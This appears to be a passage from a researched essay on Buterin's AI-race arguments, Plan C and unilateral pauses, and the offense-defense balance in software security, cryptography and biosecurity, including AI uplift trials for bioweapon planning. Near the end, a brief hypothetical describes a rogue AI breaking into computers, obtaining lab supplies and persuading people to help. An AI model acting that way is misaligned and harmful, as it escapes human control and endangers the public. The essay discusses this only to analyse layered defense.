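If a lead in AI could decide everything, it seems natural to want someone trustworthy to have it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that the United States should have it. As Buterin describes the plan, the United States would race to a decisive advantage and then essentially force China to accept a limit on how much AI it runs. Buterin thought this could combine the dangers of a race with those of central control. If limits are necessary, he would rather everyone negotiate them and follow the same ones.

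Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who helped write *AI 2027*, defended a version of the idea for companies in "Against SURA", published on October 31, 2026. SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", his name for the view that companies worried about AI must stop building it, their worried employees must quit, and worried countries must restrict it, whether or not their rivals do the same.

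Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, disagrees with Alexander's post but summarizes its reasoning. Alexander would most like a global pause, which he calls Plan A, but he doubts it will happen. He thinks much of humanity's chance of surviving comes from Plan C, a fallback without a global pause. In his view, persuading the most careful companies to stop makes Plan C worse.

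Under Plan C, as Buterin describes it, companies that take alignment seriously (trying to make AI share human values) race to widen their lead. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they agree among themselves to pause and put all their effort into making one AI safe. They release it just before less careful rivals catch up. In *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by the AI company Mechanize, Decker (2026) gives the economic reason for wanting a lead. Precautions such as closer monitoring and delays are expensive, and a company with rivals just behind it cannot afford them. If the leaders stopped now, the others would catch up, and every company would take more risks.

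The social media polls that Buterin ran in 2023 would not settle this dispute even if they were perfectly representative. Most respondents chose making everyone wait, which is close to the Plan A that Alexander also prefers. Buterin did not ask them what a careful company should do if its rivals refuse to wait.

Buterin compared Plan C with the openly nationalist talk of some American technologists and concluded that the two are nearly the same plan. In both, people decide that powerful AI is dangerous and that they are the good guys, so they had better build it first. To argue against Alexander, he cited Alexander's own earlier praise of logical debate as an "asymmetric weapon", one that works better for people who are right, whereas violence works equally well for anybody. Buterin looks for the same quality in technology, favoring tools that are better at protecting than at destroying.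 A head start in AI lacks this quality because it helps whoever is ahead.

He also doubted that the plan would work. According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), he argued that it assumes people can align a very powerful system and that the leader can stay in control under the pressure of a race. If several companies followed Plan C, each might see the others' speed or weaker safeguards as a threat, and the careful companies would race one another. Countries without a leading company would depend on a few firms abroad. He questioned whether people there would have any enforceable claim to the benefits, according to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026).

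Alexander replied within days. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes part of his reply, in which he accepted that the careful companies might fail to agree on a pause. But he had never suggested that people who try for a bargain and fail should push the better side to surrender. He opposes war, for example, but would not ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army, or ask one country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs.

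Pace replied with his own analogies. In one, drug cartels in Mexico are arming to overthrow the government, and a group of citizens arms itself to do so first, promising to arrest the cartels and restore democracy afterwards. Pace asks whether the government should reward the citizens or arrest them too.

The two sets of analogies differ in what they assume about the danger. Ukraine's weapons mainly threaten the people they are aimed at, so it matters a lot who holds them. An AI that nobody can control threatens its makers and everyone else, and good intentions help only if they lead to enough extra care. Plan C therefore works only if the careful companies are far enough ahead to finish the safety work, and actually stop to do it. Decker explains why a lead would make it feasible to stop, but a company that has spent years racing will also face pressure to carry on, both from investors and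 from its own habits.

A company can also stop racing without surrendering. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposed that a company stop training more capable models, move its staff to alignment and products, and resume if nobody else stops. The company would lose some of its lead but not all of it, and would test whether rivals are willing to follow. Irving also argued that a promise to pause if others pause is not strictly easier to get from a company than a unilateral pause, because keeping the promise would mean acting on ambiguous evidence. Alexander's argument against surrender is much weaker against this kind of unilateral pause.

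As an alternative, Buterin wants many organizations to have defensive AI so that none gains a decisive advantage, according to EconoTimes. He also suggested a "transparent sandbox", which would physically split a trained model's parameters among several jurisdictions so that no single organization could easily control them all. Like the three signatures on the hardware pause, this would require governments to cooperate. It would make an AI harder to seize, but it would not make running the AI any safer.

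Buterin sympathizes with companies in China and elsewhere that publish their models' weights, because doing so reduces everyone's dependence on a few firms. But attackers can download the models too, and nobody can recall them once they are published. Whether publishing them makes people safer depends on whether defenders benefit more from capable AI than attackers do.

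## Whether defense is winning in computer security and biology

### Better tools can help attackers first

In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Garfinkel and Dafoe modeled attackers and defenders searching the same code for flaws. An attacker gains a "zero day", a flaw unknown to the software's makers and users, by finding one that the defenders have missed. Garfinkel and Dafoe concluded that when both sides search harder, attackers benefit at first and defenders benefit later.

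Suppose a program has 100 flaws and each side independently finds any given flaw with probability *p*. On average, the attacker alone knows of 100*p*(1 − *p*) flaws. That is 9 when *p* is 0.1, because two sides that each find few flaws rarely find the same ones. It rises to 25 when *p* is 0.5, then drops to about 5 when *p* is 0.95, because the defender has found nearly all of them. Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula gives the same figures. It puts the attacker's expected number of zero days at *A*(*N* − *D*)/*N*, where *N* is the number of flaws and *A* and *D* are the numbers that the attacker and the defender find.

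Garfinkel and Dafoe assumed that attackers and defenders find software flaws independently and that no new flaws appear. But if both sides use similar AI tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps defenders. New code helps attackers if programmers write it faster than anyone checks it. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought the short-run effect of automated flaw-finding was ambiguous, but they expected defense to win in the long run if defenders can find a large majority of flaws faster than new ones appear.

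In the model, a flaw also stops mattering as soon as the defender finds it. In practice, many owners install fixes late or never, and a machine that never gets fixes is exposed to every flaw the attacker finds. The table extends the example to cover this.

| Average number of usable flaws per machine | *p* = 0.1 | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0.95 | *p* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every machine gets every fix at once | 9 | 25 | 5 | 0 |
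| One machine in ten never gets fixes | 9 | 28 | 14 | 10 |
| Half of all machines never get fixes | 10 | 38 | 50 | 50 |
| No machine gets fixes | 10 | 50 | 95 | 100 |

Once half the machines go without fixes, the later stage that favors defenders never arrives. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper on organizations with outdated security, similarly argues that the result matters in practice only if companies invest in defense.

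A single flaw can also be enough for an attacker. In the original example, even when both sides find 95 percent of the flaws, the attacker has more than a 99 percent chance of finding at least one that the defenders missed. *Offense at Scale*, by Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, emphasizes that attackers can pick the weakest point while defenders must protect every point. It adds that many defenses have relied on skilled attackers being scarce. Attacking a small clinic was rarely worth an expert's time, for example, but AI may make such attacks worthwhile.

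Defenders can respond by adding layers of protection, so that one flaw does not give an attacker full access. If each layer independently stops nine attempts in ten, one extra layer offsets a tenfold increase in attempts. In practice, an extra layer may help less than this, because layers often share weaknesses and attackers learn from failed attempts.

In October 2026, security researchers using OpenAI and Google models found two dangerous flaws in PHP before attackers did. An estimated 70 percent of websites use PHP, a programming language. The Next Web reported that its developers released emergency fixes on October 21. Word had leaked early, and the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among those that temporarily limited access to their sites. By October 26, according to SC Media UK, attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but nobody had reported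 mass exploitation. This is encouraging, although five days is a short time and abandoned websites may stay vulnerable for years.

### Proving that software is correct

Buterin would rather get rid of flaws than race attackers to find them. He published the essay "A shallow dive into formal verification" on May 18, 2026. According to Kumar's *AI + Formal Verification*, Buterin thinks programming is moving toward what Yoichi Hirai calls its "final form". Programmers state precisely what a program must do. AI can then help write very fast code and a mathematical proof that the code meets this specification, and a simple program checks the proof. A proof can cover every possible input, while tests cover only the inputs someone thought to try. Nobody has to trust the AI, because the checker rejects faulty proofs.

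Formal verification checks a program only against its specification, so it can miss errors that the specification doesn't rule out. If a specification says that a sorting program must return a list in order, but not that it must keep every item, a program that always returns an empty list will pass. Buterin also accepts that proving one layer correct does not guarantee that the whole system behaves as intended, according to Particle.news' *Buterin Says AI-Assisted Formal Verification Could Be Software's Final Form*. The best candidates he names include Ethereum's consensus rules and its zero-knowledge proofs, where a mistake could be extremely expensive. Old hospital software is a much harder case, because often nobody has written down exactly what it should do.

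Proving that an encryption program is written correctly also doesn't prove that its encryption is secure. The encryption still relies on some mathematical problem being hard to solve, and for nearly all modern cryptography, nobody has proved that the problem is hard.

### Cryptography in 2026

Cryptography has long been one of the best examples of a defensive advantage. With an ideal cipher, each extra bit in a key doubles the work of guessing the key and adds almost no work for the user. But the advantage disappears if someone finds a much better method than guessing.

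AI has begun to find such methods. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. HAWK had survived two years of expert review as a candidate for a US standard. According to Birch's *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (2026), the Anthropic model Claude Mythos Preview worked largely on its own for about 60 hours. For around $100,000, it found a hidden symmetry that roughly halves the scheme's effective key strength. For the smallest test version, the work of recovering a key fell by a factor of about 67 million, from about 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸. HAWK's designers confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme. This was a success for defense because the flaw was found before anyone used HAWK to protect real systems.

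On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They said there was no immediate threat to the public, and that the new US standards for resisting quantum computers use different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. Both companies now plan to switch their systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

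Replacing an algorithm is harder than fixing a bug, because devices that communicate with one another must all support the new algorithm. Replacing it also doesn't protect encrypted messages that a spy has already stored, because the spy can read them once the old encryption fails.

On December 6 the Ethereum Foundation, which supports Ethereum's development, warned that today's computers could attack a cryptographic system used in privacy apps such as Tornado Cash. Abrams (2026) reports in *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak* that the foundation considered Ethereum itself and ordinary wallets safe but urged Tornado Cash users to withdraw their money. Tornado Cash depends on zero-knowledge proofs, the tool Buterin emphasized for cyber defense. Anyone who could forge these proofs could take other people's deposits.

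Buterin had anticipated some of this. In October he urged developers to prepare for weaknesses in both conventional and quantum-resistant cryptography (Ishtiaque, 2026, *AI Could Weaken Ethereum Security as Cryptographic Risks Grow, Vitalik Buterin Warns*). He was especially worried about lattices, the mathematics behind one of the new signature standards, but warned people against moving their money in a hurry.

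By December 6, Buterin thought that the cryptography with which Ethereum's validators sign blocks was "maybe within nation-state reach, in any case no longer comfortably safe". Halvorsen (2026), in *Buterin Says Ethereum Validator Crypto Is No Longer Comfortably Safe*, notes that Buterin was relying on unverified rumors. Ethereum's developers have shifted their plans toward cryptography based on hash functions, which scramble data in a way nobody knows how to reverse. Zero-knowledge proofs can also use hash functions, though this usually makes the proofs larger. According to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Warns AI May Weaken Some Cryptographic Systems*, Buterin does not expect AI to break existing algorithms completely, but thinks some systems may need longer keys, which would slow them down.

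If he is right, defense in cryptography will remain easy, since anyone can use the new algorithms. But Buterin had to plan around rumors while a few companies and the US government knew where the weaknesses were. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since paused their research on breaking cryptography at the government's request. The pause leaves less for spies to steal, but defenders also get fewer warnings. The investor Nic Carter expects Chinese open-weight models to make the same discoveries six to nine months later, while Mowshowitz guesses closer to twelve. Small communities can run the new defenses themselves, but for now they depend on those companies and the government to tell them what needs replacing.

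### Why attackers may have the edge in biology

Defenders have a harder time in biology. Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with germs to later work, but they explained that for their result to hold, defenders need to spend enough to cover every point of attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubted that a warship could do this against missiles. In their model of that case, doubling the missiles on both sides doubles the expected hits. Covering every point looks difficult against a pandemic too. Developers can copy a software fix to a million machines almost for free, but vaccinating a million people takes a million doses and a lot of work.

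Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, is among the best-known critics who think attack has the advantage. A germ spreads by itself after one release, so the attacker's cost does not grow with the number of victims, but the defenders' cost does. Esvelt also worries that as biotechnology gets cheaper and scientists publish more, many more people will be able to cause a pandemic.

A pathogen can also spread faster than people can develop a vaccine. CEPI, a coalition that funds vaccine development, wants the world to be able to produce a vaccine within 100 days of identifying a new threat. The first Covid vaccines were authorized about 11 months after the virus's genome was published. If infections doubled every three days with nothing to slow them, one case would become more than eight billion within 100 days. Real outbreaks slow down as people become immune or more careful, but even a vaccine ready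 in 100 days could miss most of the first wave.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) explains that better AI might not help defenders enough, because even a very capable model for predicting proteins may not easily find cures for toxic agents developed with a weaker one. This is a problem for Buterin's hope that a world with much better medicine could also block a new disease, since designing a cure is a different task from designing a harmful agent.

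### Defenses against unknown germs

Esvelt still sees a role for defense. He favors equipment that works without anyone knowing which germ is coming, and Buterin largely agrees with him on this.

Clean air is the most obvious example, because it protects against any airborne germ. Suppose ventilation replaces a room's air twice an hour, and filters and lamps raise this to the equivalent of 12 times. If the air is well mixed, people breathe in about a sixth as much virus. A standard model puts the chance of infection at 1 − *e*^(−*d*), where *d* is the average number of infectious doses a person inhales. With ordinary exposure, where *d* might start at 0.3, the cleaner air lowers the risk from 26 percent to 5 percent. In the most dangerous rooms, where *d* might start at 3, the risk falls from 95 percent to 39 percent, which is a smaller drop in proportion.

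Far-ultraviolet lamps could clean the air without the noise of fans. Their light damages microbes but barely gets past the outermost layer of the skin or the surface of the eye. In a 2022 experiment in a room-sized chamber, Ewan Eadie and colleagues found that the lamps cut airborne bacteria by about 98 percent. Protecting people in everyday life is harder. A randomized trial of germicidal ultraviolet units in shared areas of Australian care homes, published in 2025, found fewer respiratory infections in its main analysis, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Residents could still infect one another in rooms without the units. Researchers also need more evidence on the long-term safety of far-ultraviolet light and on the ozone the lamps produce.

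Good respirators would help where the air is still dangerous. A reusable one costs roughly $30, so equipping 50 million essential workers would cost about $1.5 billion. This could keep food, water and electricity available even during a very deadly pandemic, if the workers had well-fitting respirators before it started.

Early detection gives all the other measures more time. Laboratories can sequence the genetic material in sewage and look for anything growing quickly, even if nobody has seen it before. If infections double every three days, noticing an outbreak when it has reached one person in 100,000 instead of one in 1,000 gains about 20 days. Faster vaccines could use that time, but they need steady funding. In August 2025 the US health department began winding down 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million, on mRNA vaccines, which are the quickest kind to design.

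These defenses cost little compared with a pandemic, and an attacker would find it hard to design an airborne germ that gets around all of them. But most buildings don't have them yet. Critics are probably right that attackers have the advantage in biology today, but that is little evidence of who would have it after 20 years of serious investment.

### Whether AI helps novices

Laboratory work has also been an obstacle for attackers, because it takes skill that is hard to learn from books. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, yet its biological attacks in the 1990s failed. AI could remove much of this obstacle if it can teach that skill.

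In a trial Anthropic reported in May 2025, small groups had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. People with only the internet scored 25 percent on average, while those who also had Claude Opus 4 scored 63 percent. Anthropic released the model with stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that such help was dangerous.

In a 2026 study by researchers at Scale AI, an AI data company, and SecureBio, a nonprofit Esvelt co-founded, novices answered difficult biology questions on computers. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts without AI on three of four tests.

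A trial of actual laboratory work gave a different result. In summer 2025 Active Site, a nonprofit research group, randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI or only the internet while attempting standard laboratory tasks over eight weeks. In the AI group, 5.2 percent finished the core sequence, compared with 6.6 percent of the internet group. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. A later analysis of the combined results estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6.

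The laboratory trial is the most relevant of the three because an attacker would have to carry out a plan as well as write it. The trial suggests that the AI of mid-2025 did not turn many novices into capable laboratory workers. But it was too small to rule out a substantial benefit, and AI might help people with some training more than it helps novices. Models have also improved greatly since then, so the result is weak reassurance about the AI of late 2026.

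### Mirror life

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* about mirror bacteria, a danger that defenders might not be able to handle at all. Many of life's molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, but living things consistently use only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems recognize germs largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to detect it, and many of the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check could not attack it. The scientists feared that mirror bacteria could spread through the environment and cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants, and air filters would do little against a germ in soil or food.

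The group thought that creating a mirror organism was probably at least a decade away, and recommended that nobody try unless new evidence showed it would be safe. Some of its members had previously worked toward making mirror cells. At meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025, scientists widely agreed that nobody should make mirror organisms. They disagreed about where to set the limits, because individual mirror molecules, which the body breaks down slowly, could make useful drugs.

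This episode supports Nielsen's view that some things are best left undiscovered, but it also shows that restraint does not always require secrecy. The scientists could publish and debate their reasons because the danger was still years away and building a mirror organism would take much expertise.

### Whether one defense can make up for another

Buterin argues that strong defense in one domain can make up for weakness in another. This makes sense when an attack has to pass through several domains. Suppose a rogue AI must break into computers, obtain laboratory supplies and persuade people to help, and has an even chance of success at each step. It succeeds one time in eight. If better computer security cuts its chance at the first step to one in ten, it succeeds one time in 40, even though the other defenses haven't improved.

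Improving defense in one domain helps much less when an attacker can choose among several. Suppose an attacker can try three separate ways to cause a disaster, each with a 50 percent chance of success. The chance that at least one works is about 88 percent. If better defense cuts the chance of success for one of them to 10 percent, the overall chance falls only to about 78 percent.

Critics object that cyber defense does nothing against a pandemic. Secure computers could stop someone from stealing a dangerous AI model or tampering with the systems that screen orders for synthetic DNA, but they would not stop a skilled person who already had a laboratory and the necessary materials. Savings from cheap cyber defense could help pay for air filters and respirators, but people would still have to buy and install them before an outbreak.
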